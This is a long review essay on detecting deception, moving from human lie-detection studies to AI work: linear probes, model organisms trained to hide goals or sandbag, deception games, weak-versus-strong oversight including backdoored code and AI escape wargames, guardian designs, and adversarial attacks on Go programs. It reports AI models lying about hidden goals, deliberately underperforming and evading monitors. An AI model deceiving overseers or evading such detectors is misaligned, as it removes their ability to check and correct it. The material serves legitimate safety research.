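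This is the best experimental evidence that thinking about a liar's strategy helps to catch him. The method requires second-order theory of mind, because it depends on what the suspect believes the interviewer knows. However, the psychologists who designed the method did most of this reasoning. The trainees learned a procedure in an afternoon and made their final decision by simply comparing what the suspect had said with what was in the file. The students who watched the recordings needed even less theory, since they had no training and still did better when the interviewer had held back the evidence. Reasoning about the liar's strategy helped create an inconsistency that people could then notice without doing that reasoning themselves.

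The comparison is reliable only if the evidence is accurate. If the witness had confused the suspect's car with a similar one, an honest suspect would have contradicted the file by telling the truth. The interviewers in these experiments didn't face this problem, because all their evidence was accurate.

It is also unclear how well the method works on suspects who know about it. In a student thesis, Ahlgren gave 20 of 40 participants similar training and had all 40 interrogate a computer-generated suspect in a fictional terrorism case. The trained participants were better at recognising truthful suspects. But the simulated suspects followed rules based on how people had behaved in earlier research, so they couldn't invent a new way to respond.

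### Judging by detail alone

Verschuere and colleagues tried something much simpler. They asked people to judge how detailed a statement was and to ignore everything else. Details include people, places, actions, objects and the timing of events. One of the accounts they used mentions a cleaner with a cart, some butterflies for a light festival and a poster offering money for taking part in brain research. (The paper doesn't say whether the writer was lying.)

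Nine studies tested lie detection with written statements, transcripts, videos and live interviews. In the first four, people free to use any cue barely distinguished lies from truths, while people who judged only detail, or only whether someone could check the details, rated true statements clearly higher than lies. Across the studies, accuracy with the detail rule ranged from 59% to 79%. The best result came from live interviews with 44 people, in which the interviewers scored each account out of ten for detail and believed anyone who scored six or more. They correctly classified 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars.

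In one experiment, adding cues made judges less accurate. People who judged only detail were right 66% of the time, while those who also judged emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory were right 59% of the time. Judging only how much the speaker avoided eye contact hardly separated liars from truth-tellers, so relying on a single cue works only if the cue is a good one.

This supports the pattern-detection camp, since a judge can count details without asking what a liar is trying to do. In five of the experiments' conditions, the judges didn't know the task involved lying. Still, somebody had to find out which pattern to look for, and the pattern allows only limited accuracy. In two sets of statements, trained coders found differences in detail between truths and lies of about 0.7 and 1 standard deviations. A judge who made perfect use of a cue that strong would be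 right roughly 63% to 68% of the time.

Liars might also adapt by adding details to seem credible. Verschuere and colleagues warn that people with more at stake may do this, but their experiments didn't test it. According to *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012), liars give fewer details when lying is mentally demanding, but they can reduce the demand by working out likely questions and answers beforehand, which could make adding details easier. Zickfeld and Elbæk, in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, re-examine the two experiments that compared one cue with several, but those experiments can't show what happens when liars know the rule.

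The double agent Garbo would probably have passed a test like this easily, because the British prepared the details in his reports carefully.

### How most lies come to light

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, developed truth-default theory to explain why people are so easy to deceive. It holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true, and start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. On this theory, people discover most lies afterwards, through outside evidence or a confession, and seldom from the liar's behaviour at the time.

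Believing people by default is sensible when most of them are honest. If one statement in 50 is a lie, somebody who believes everything will be right 98% of the time. Bond and DePaulo estimate that their judges would be right only about 60% of the time if there were almost no lies, because they would wrongly doubt so many true statements. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data from Levine's perspective, and considers how making half the statements false, as experiments usually do, affects the results.

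Bond and DePaulo describe 2002 research in which Park, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie. Few said the liar's behaviour had given it away. Respondents said the discovery took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people. This matches how Ames was exposed through his bank records and Hanssen through a Russian source. But memories of discovered lies are a biased sample, because people can't describe lies they never discovered and may forget minor ones they saw through immediately.

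The theory doesn't fit neatly into any of the three camps. Outside evidence can reveal a lie to somebody who has no theory of the liar's mind, but he may start looking for that evidence because he sees a motive to lie. Psychologists have also studied such evidence less than behaviour. In their review of the newer approaches, Masip and Herrero describe research on evidence from the surrounding context as "still scant".

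### Students' lies and planned deceptions

Most of these experiments are very different from espionage. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, the typical statement lasted 52 seconds. Most of the judges were students, who usually assessed strangers and could not check anything. Researchers often told people to lie, so the liars included some people who would never have chosen to.

Unaided judgement is probably inaccurate for planned deception too. Judges were less accurate when liars had time to prepare, and a professional deceiver has far more time than a student. Higher stakes don't seem to make lies easier to detect, since people who badly want to be believed tend to look dishonest whether or not they are lying. Bond and DePaulo also mention studies of murderers' lies and police interrogations, and say that accuracy on high-stakes lies was still within a few points of 50%.

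But a guardian with several years could do better than 54%. The participants had only one short statement, whereas a security service can compare many statements with travel records, bank accounts and what other people say. The deceiver can also use those years to build trust, as Garbo's handlers did, and an hour-long experiment can't test this.

The accuracy figures for the two improved methods are the least likely to carry over, because both were tested on liars who had no reason to expect them. A trained agent can prepare a detailed story and admit any fact that has an innocent explanation. Ames had permission to meet the Soviet diplomat who carried his documents, so he could have described their lunches to an interviewer without contradicting anything in the file. To catch him, the interviewer would have needed to hold back evidence that his cover story didn't explain, such as the cash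 deposits that followed the lunches.

She would also have needed to keep the file secret from him. The strategic use of evidence relies on the suspect not knowing what the interviewer knows. That is easy to arrange with a student who has just stolen from a briefcase, but harder with a mole like Hanssen, who regularly searched the FBI's case files for his own name.

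## How AI systems fare as detectors of deception

Developers can record what happens inside an AI model while it answers a question. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that used such recordings to identify which of two models was lying. Researchers had trained one model to pursue a hidden goal, and both models denied having that goal, so only the first model's denial was false. With the models' written reasoning removed, the two conversations had the same structure, so nobody could have identified the liar by reading them. The detector caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones.

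This detector used no theory of why a model would hide a goal, and it was tiny compared with the models it was applied to. It is one of a class of detectors called probes, the simplest of which is the linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers known as activations. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, has 40 layers that produce 5,120 numbers each. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

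score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. To find the weights, researchers run the model on examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, and adjust the weights until the deceptive ones tend to score higher. Suppose there were two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b was zero. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would score 2.5, while activations of 0.2 and 1 would score −0.6. A probe that flagged scores above 1 would flag only the first pair.

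The probe detects patterns and is a far shallower guardian than the deceiver. It computes a weighted sum, which can't represent a plan or a belief, but it can detect that the model is saying something false if the model's activations reflect this. The probe has evidence from inside the deceiver, whereas the Aleph mechanism had only a sender's offers.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a probe on simple factual statements that a model processed under instructions to be honest or deceptive. Their tests included a model playing a stock trader who could lie to his boss about using inside information. The probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

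In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the published code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe's score for a response was the average over all its tokens. When they corrected this, the hit rate fell to 73.2%.

The correction matters less than it seems if deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about 9% of the responses the original probe flags would be deceptive, compared with 7% for the corrected probe. Most flagged responses would be honest in either case, so lowering the false-alarm rate would help more than raising the hit rate.

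Some probes miss most deceptions when researchers allow few false alarms. Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for detecting falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the researchers accepted false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they accepted 1%.

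Even a 2% false-alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that takes many turns. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would have about a one in three chance of setting off at least one.

The agents in *AgentDecept* ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed a record of their actions through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations. So a probe can get some evidence of deception from a model that is only following what another model did, though here the evidence was too weak to catch most deceivers without many false alarms.

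### Lies the probe hasn't seen before

A guardian is more useful if it can detect lies unlike those it learned from. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors for this ability. They began with 31 models that lied on instruction, and all four detectors did better on the more capable models. The models ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Simple detectors did not do worse as the liars became more capable, as they should have if a guardian needed to reason as deeply as the deceiver. One possible reason is that a more capable model has a clearer internal representation of whether its answer is true. But these models weren't trying to evade the detectors, so the result doesn't show that capable models would be easy to catch if they tried to avoid detection.

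The detectors did much worse on lies that came from training. Cooney and colleagues made 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have an undesirable trait so that researchers can study it. One type assumed that every user was a woman. It used the feminine form of the verb when it translated "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French. But when a user asked directly whether it thought he was male or female, it said it had no information about his gender.

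| Detector | Accuracy on instructed lies | Accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

*Accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.*

The remaining detector, another AI model called GPT-5.5 Pro, read the organisms' written reasoning and scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It was the only one of the four that could plausibly match the deceivers' depth, but it didn't have to work out their plans because they had written them down. For example, the organism that assumed its users were women wrote in its reasoning that it should deny knowing this. Cooney and colleagues had also kept only the lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden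 belief, which favoured a detector that read it.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results from probes on seven types of organism from the same project, plus one of their own. They trained the probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a falsehood. In many of these conversations, a model gives a true or false answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the model says yes or no. The probes also used more of the model's activity. The most elaborate is a small nonlinear neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

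None of the training examples depended on knowing that a model had a secret goal, but this probe still had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that assumed a user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths. The median was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for both of Cooney and colleagues' probes on trained lies. The tests weren't identical, but broader training examples and a more elaborate probe seem to have helped a good deal.

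However, a much simpler method worked equally well on these organisms, also with a median AUROC of 0.91. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each one "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how much probability it gave to admitting the lie compared with denying it.

The probes also did well on political falsehoods. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects, but sometimes answer the same question truthfully. On every model but the smallest, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, including a simple average of linear probes from several layers. The researchers used only answers that another AI model had judged clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, so this test left out the difficult cases.

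Tests on their own organism revealed a different weakness. When its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer, it steered the user towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. With free users it behaved normally. It still denied having this goal if a free user asked, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials, no more than for honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense "believe" that it has no such goal with free users. If so, a guardian that questions it only in that setting might miss the goal.

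### When language models deceive each other

Researchers can also compare deceivers and detectors by having language models play games in which some players have secret roles. *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) is an early example. Its game put several models in a house, where one of them had to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors discussed it and voted to banish somebody. The more advanced model was the better killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. It didn't seem to act differently during the murders, so O'Gara attributes its success to being more persuasive in the discussions.

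In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games with 18 models. In each game, five crewmates try to complete tasks on a spaceship while two impostors kill them and pretend to work. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to throw out. The models knew the rules but received no suggestions about how to deceive.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave each model two chess-style Elo ratings, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the other models but no better as crewmates. The researchers infer that progress in AI was improving deception more than detection.

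That may be true of these models, all of which were available by April 2025, but the crewmate rating is a poor measure of detection. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. A good crewmate is also only one of five, often with weaker teammates, while an impostor is one of two. Even a crewmate who is excellent at spotting impostors might therefore make little difference to the result.

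Linear probes did far better than the players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained one on examples unrelated to the game, then used it on Phi-4 as the model played. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, which they define as trying to mislead others with true or false statements.

The comparison favours the probe, because it reads the activations of a model that has been told whether it is an impostor, while the other players have only what they see and hear. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their detectors might simply be picking up the assigned role. As with the moles Ames and Hanssen, access to the right information may have mattered more than reasoning.

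Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried detectors based on activation patterns that already had descriptions in words. One, described as responding to contexts involving deception, had an AUROC of 0.18, which means it usually responded more strongly to innocent players than to deceptive ones. They suggest that it was reacting to players who were analysing deception rather than practising it, in which case a guardian that relied on it would have accused the players trying to identify the deceiver.

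### How a gap in ability affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens when a weaker model has to guard against a stronger one. They tested models in four games and gave each model a rating as a guard and another as a deceiver. If the deceiver's rating is D and the guard's is G, the guard's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − G)/400))

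A guard with the same rating as the deceiver wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These are ratings for a particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which reflect people's preferences between models' answers. They fitted lines for how skill at each game increased with general ability, then used the lines to predict how often oversight would succeed if the deceiver were 400 points ahead in general ability.

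| Game | Guard's task | Whose play improves more with general ability | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | The guard's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The guard's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | The deceiver's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a role-played AI system from escaping | The guard's | 9.4% |

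The predictions favor the guard because they allow intermediate models to help. A trusted weak model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so if two steps each work 70% of the time, both succeed only 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best result.

The guard's higher success rate in Debate is weak evidence of skill, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. At this gap, none of the four games gives much reason to trust a weaker guard. In Wargames, the deceivers evidently had a large advantage from the start. Their cleverness explains little of the guard's low success rate, since greater general ability barely improved their play.

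In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because their malicious programs were more likely to work. Here too, working programs were no more likely to get past the guard when a more capable model wrote them.

In Mafia, detection improved faster with general ability than deception did, the opposite of the result from *Among Us*. Unlike the crew in *Among Us*, the villagers in Mafia have no tasks to complete, so they can win only by finding the killer. Engels and colleagues also matched one guard model against one deceiver model, so a better guard presumably improved the whole team of villagers.

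The guards were free to use patterns or reason about intentions, and in one Mafia game they tried both. A villager called Emma worked out that if she were the killer, she would try to look cooperative, then realised that she was already doing that. Another villager proposed going back to what the players had done. Emma's reasoning about the killer's strategy was sensible, but it couldn't distinguish the killer from an innocent player who behaved the same way.

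An ability gap stops mattering if the guard already plays perfectly. Engels and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. Once a model has found this strategy, more intelligence helps neither it nor its opponent. Advocates of well-chosen rules hope for this kind of protection, but Engels and colleagues assumed no such limit on the benefit of intelligence when they calculated the success rates for their four oversight games.

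### What gives a language model a theory of its opponents

A language model may need a record of its opponents' past actions more than it needs expertise in the game. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude play poker against each other in sessions of 100 hands. The sessions varied in whether the players could keep notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

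Players with notes began by labeling opponents with words such as "aggressive". Within 8 to 15 hands they were writing predictions, for example that a player who stopped betting at a certain point probably had a weak hand. Some went on to second-order reasoning, for example that an opponent knew they played cautiously and would therefore believe a bluff. This happened with or without the strategy advice. Players without notes showed no such reasoning in any of their ten sessions.

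Players in every group bluffed, but only those with notes bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold. They did so in 18% of hands when they also had the strategy advice and in 12% when they didn't.

But a detailed theory of an opponent can be wrong. When Lin and Hou checked 56 of the players' descriptions against how the opponents actually played, only 55.4% were right about the direction in which an opponent differed from the rest of the table, which isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing. The opponents were all copies of the same model, so there may not have been many differences to find. Some players were also told they could write files while others were forbidden to, so some of the benefit may have come from being invited to reflect.

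Telling a model to reason more deeply may not work. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) told 11 small models that process images and text either to consider another player's beliefs or to ignore them. The instruction did not reliably change how the models behaved in a game about guiding or misleading someone looking for a reward.

The poker study somewhat supports the idea that guardians can learn to model intentions from experience, but it doesn't show that their models will be accurate. A security service that keeps good files would have an advantage over one that reviews each report separately, even if both reason equally deeply.

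### The intent behind the labels

Researchers need a concept of intent to decide which examples are deceptive, even though a probe doesn't need one. Smith and colleagues think this labeling step is the main obstacle to testing deception detectors, and they give several examples of how the labels can be wrong.

In one case, researchers instructed Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then falsely claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise, so the researchers concluded that the instruction had probably changed what it believed about itself. Labelling the claim as a lie would therefore penalise a good detector for not flagging it.

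In another, Gemini played a secret service agent whom the President asked about a possible security breach. It assured him that everything was secure, and described the agent's posture and steady voice as though it were writing a novel. Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience.

In their oddest example, a user told Gemma, another Google model, that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him make a weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so deliberately to obstruct him. It knowingly said something false, but a deceiver would be unlikely to admit that.

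Labelling examples by a model's written reasoning avoids some of these doubts. But if researchers count an answer as deceptive only when the model writes that it intends to deceive, they will label every deceiver that doesn't state its intent as honest. A detector could then get a perfect score just by looking for talk of deception. Cooney and colleagues call the labelling problem circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that they can already detect some other way.

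Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by training probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, rather than intent to deceive. They count the model as believing a fact if the conversation clearly states it, if the model affirms it once they remove the pressure to lie, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Most of their training examples meet the first condition, so anyone can check those labels by reading the conversation.

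This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out some of the best deceptions. The double agent Garbo's letter about the convoy to North Africa was true, and it deceived the Germans by making him look reliable. A falsehood detector would have passed it. To catch him with one, the Germans would have had to make him lie by asking whether he was working for the British. Smith and colleagues suggest using falsehood detectors in roughly this way, by questioning a model after each test.

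Whether a statement is labelled a lie still depends on what the model believes, which can be disputed. The probe scored only 0.63 on the organism that did badly at maths on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this habit when it denied it. They found some support for this with another method of reading activations, and the probe's score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the habit. Their explanation may well be right, but if researchers can always say that a missed lie wasn't a lie, they can excuse any failure, much as believers in the KGB's master plot did. These researchers reduced that risk by running further tests that could have gone against them.

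Some probes may detect something closer to intent than to falsehood. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that probes trained on instructed dishonesty didn't separate true from false answers when nobody had told the model to be dishonest. They think this is because the model wasn't trying to deceive. The probes might instead have learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to pretend, which would make them much less useful against a model that decides to lie for its own reasons.

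Intent modelling thus helps build these detectors even if the finished detector uses only patterns. Hartwig's police trainees similarly benefited from psychologists' reasoning about liars without having to repeat it. However, the researchers' examples may not resemble the deceiver that the guardian eventually meets. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training examples are largely artificial. They also point to recent incidents in which autonomous AI agents escaped their restricted environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people.

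## Can a guardian stay narrow and still be robust?

A linear probe is about as narrow as a guardian can be. It only computes a score, so there is no risk of it seizing power. A guardian that understood deceivers' plans would be harder to trust, especially if it could also act on its conclusions. Researchers who have proposed AI guardians disagree about which of these abilities to restrict.

### The AI Nanny

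In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposes limiting how fast the guardian can improve itself. He thinks that nobody can stop technology from advancing and that people will need less and less money and skill to do great damage with it. His "AI Nanny" would keep the world under control while people worked out how to build vastly more intelligent machines safely.

Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes an AI nanny that would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would strongly inhibit it from changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to block technologies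 that threatened its work, listen to suggestions that it was misreading its goals, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The paper also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligent machines forever.

This is nearly the opposite of a narrow guardian, and it relies on being cleverer than everyone it watches. When critics ask how the nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel tells them to imagine an intelligent person supervising a roomful of chimps. That explains how the nanny might stop people from building a rival, but not how it would detect an existing rival that reasoned more deeply. The limit on self-improvement would also keep the nanny from catching up.

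An undetected rival would also weaken Goertzel's case that the nanny is safe. Some researchers expect AI systems to seek power whatever their goals. Goertzel answers that this applies mainly to systems competing with rough equals, and that the nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got past its defences.

He admits that nobody can specify the nanny's goals perfectly, and that it might misread even an instruction to consider whether it was misreading them. LessWrong's *nanny ai* summarises a broader objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argue that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a superintelligent AI safe, so building the nanny first would save little work.

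### A guardian that predicts but doesn't act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would restrict the guardian's agency without limiting its intelligence. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and the ability to act in the world. A completely paralysed person, for example, may be highly intelligent but can't act. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, and that removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

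Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and would only answer questions with probabilities. One component, the world model, would propose theories to explain its observations, giving more weight to those that were simpler and fitted the data better. Another, the inference machine, would estimate how probable an answer is by averaging over the theories. As a guardrail for another AI, the system would estimate the chance that a proposed action would do harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

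Suppose an AI agent asks to switch off one of a software project's automated tests, as Jia Tan did before he planted the xz backdoor. The guardrail gives a 70% probability to routine maintenance, which has a 1% chance of causing harm, and 30% to a hidden attack, which has a 60% chance. The average risk is:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 18.7%

With a 5% limit on average risk, the guardrail blocks the request even though the most likely explanation is innocent. It does this without determining whether the request is deceptive. But with a more realistic probability of 1% for the attack, the average risk would have been only 1.6%, and the guardrail would have allowed the request.

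The design also addresses a weakness in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game, where the receiver couldn't consider a type of sender that wasn't on its list. Bengio and colleagues put no limit on how long a theory can be, so in principle their system could consider any deceiver. They also want it to treat "someone wrote X" as the observation and the truth of X as only one possible cause, alongside the writer's intentions. A German officer following this rule would have recorded only that the double agent Garbo had reported a second invasion, then compared the possible reasons for the report, including that the British controlled him.

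Every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability, so a theory that is 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. This penalty would be a good defence against the master plot theory that misled the CIA about Nosenko. It would also count against the correct explanation of Garbo, since "the British control him and are building up trust" takes longer to state than "he is a good spy". To reach the correct explanation, the system would need strong evidence, or earlier cases that made such deceptions seem ordinary.

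### Modelling a plan without having one

Bengio and colleagues claim that it is possible to study agents scientifically without being an agent, and that their system, the Scientist AI, could learn to predict deceivers this way. This seems right about goals. A historian can work out what Garbo's handlers wanted without wanting it too. But a system that can predict a skilled deceiver's next step can also supply that step to anyone who asks. They acknowledge that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. They propose using another copy of the system to screen questions and answers, and say that laws and treaties will also be necessary.

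Their paper also considers how goals might arise by accident. Predictions can change what they predict, as when a forecast influences an election, so a system trained for long-term accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable. They would therefore train theirs on fixed data, so that it could improve only by changing its parameters. Users could also ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. It would keep no memory between questions, making a long-term scheme harder to pursue.

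The system might still settle on a theory of the world that contains a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the agenda would make the theory longer and take computing power away from prediction, but they call for more research.

They argue that a guardrail must be "at least as cognitively capable" as the AI it guards, or that AI could easily get around it. They therefore accept something close to the demand for comparable strategic depth, but deny that a guardian needs goals to meet it. Their paper presents a plan for such a system and doesn't demonstrate one. Researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories about particular subjects. The first guardrail would be an existing language model with further training, which may already have picked up from human writing the habits that the long-term design is supposed to avoid.

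### A guardian that can't model minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" would have the opposite restriction. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the AI safety reference work Arbital, defines it as an AI that may not model minds, human or AI, in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. It could be brilliant at engineering but would have only a crude idea of what people think. One reason the entry gives for the restriction, among several, is that an AI with a detailed model of its programmers could deceive and manipulate them.

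Yudkowsky's genie, though not designed as a guardian, could notice many signs of deception. It could detect that logins had become half a second slower, or that Ames's bank deposits followed his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. It could even run the tests that Alon and colleagues gave their shallow receiver, if the approved models included simple ones such as "greedy" and "random".

The genie could explain only part of what it noticed. It should be able to trace the slow logins to malicious code, since that takes knowledge of computers, but it would struggle to judge whether Jia Tan had planted the code or was the victim of a break-in. It could establish that some of the KGB's stories about careless agents were false, but not why the KGB was spreading them.

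The genie could follow rules for responding, such as restoring the last safe version of a program or cancelling a suspect's access. It couldn't feed a double agent false information to mislead his controllers, because that requires a model of what they would believe. Somebody else would also have to choose its rules and revise them when deceivers adapted.

Enforcing the ban may be harder than working under it. According to Arbital, the designers would need to recognise every attempt to model a person, including indirect attempts through things people have influenced. Bank deposits and login times are examples. A genie that couldn't model them would be useless against spies, but one that learned to predict them very well might also learn a lot about the people behind them.

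In a comment on the entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also finds it hard to imagine an AI that people can control until it starts thinking about them. If one existed, he would take this as a sign of a deeper fault that would cause trouble anyway. His first objection is weaker for a guardian than for a general assistant, since a guardian can be useful while doing very little.

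### Beating a Go champion by playing badly

A narrow guardian would be less attractive if it were easy to fool. The best-known evidence that narrow systems can be easy to fool comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public.

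The first adversary got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It took 0.13% of the computing power that went into KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers stopped it with a rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the protected program.

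They resumed the attack with a new adversary, which found a better trick: it led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take a powerful home computer more than an hour, it still lost 72% of games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until about a move before it lost the ring.

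The adversary's advantage over KataGo was an accurate model of its opponent. It predicted KataGo's moves using KataGo's own neural network, while KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself, predicted an opponent's moves by working out what it would play. General skill and unusually deep planning don't explain the adversary's success, because amateurs can beat it and searching further ahead didn't help it much.

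This gives some support to the intent-modelling camp, but KataGo didn't need a theory of the adversary to defend itself. A person who knows the trick can see from the board that the ring is in danger. KataGo lacked a piece of knowledge about Go, and looking further ahead only partly made up for it.

The result also raises a problem for the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues illustrate their design with Go, because its rules fit on one page while playing well takes a large neural network. KataGo had the exact rules and could generate as many practice games as its computers allowed, but its network still misjudged one kind of position. Bengio and colleagues want their system to recognise when its estimates are unreliable, which KataGo evidently couldn't do here. It is unknown whether their system could do this against someone searching for its blind spots.

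### Three attempts at a repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games with a variation of the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

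| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known tricks, December 2023 version | New "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known tricks, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | The attacker's final version | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
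| Nine rounds against an attacker | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Adapted ring trick | 65,536 | 78% |

*The "positions examined" are the defender's.*

The defences did make attacks take more computing power, and the newly trained attacker almost never won once its opponent looked further ahead. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, and even the final attacker of the nine rounds took only 26%. Most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring trick. Human players can defend against all of these versions in much the same way, but the defenders apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes rings dangerous.

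Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against an attack that doesn't change takes little computing power. They therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, though in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They also suggest training methods like those behind successful poker and Stratego programs, or a defender that keeps learning while under attack.

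Those poker and Stratego programs may also have weaknesses. A champion's failure to find one in Stratego is weak evidence that none exists, since Go players had used KataGo for years without exploiting the ring trick. Playing against a program trained to search for weaknesses is a much harder test than playing against a champion.

### What this means for a detector

A detector can fail in the same way. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer, and an attacking program that learned to fool it. Further training cut successful attacks at the network's weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339. The attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning, describes a similar cycle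 in which defenders respond to particular attacks and attackers move on to whatever remains undefended.

A probe's accuracy on a fixed collection of lies is therefore poor evidence of how well it will catch a deceiver trying to evade it. But these experiments don't show that narrowness is the problem, because none of them compared a narrow guardian with a more general one of equal skill. Tseng and colleagues note that large language models, which are much more general, also fail badly against hostile inputs.

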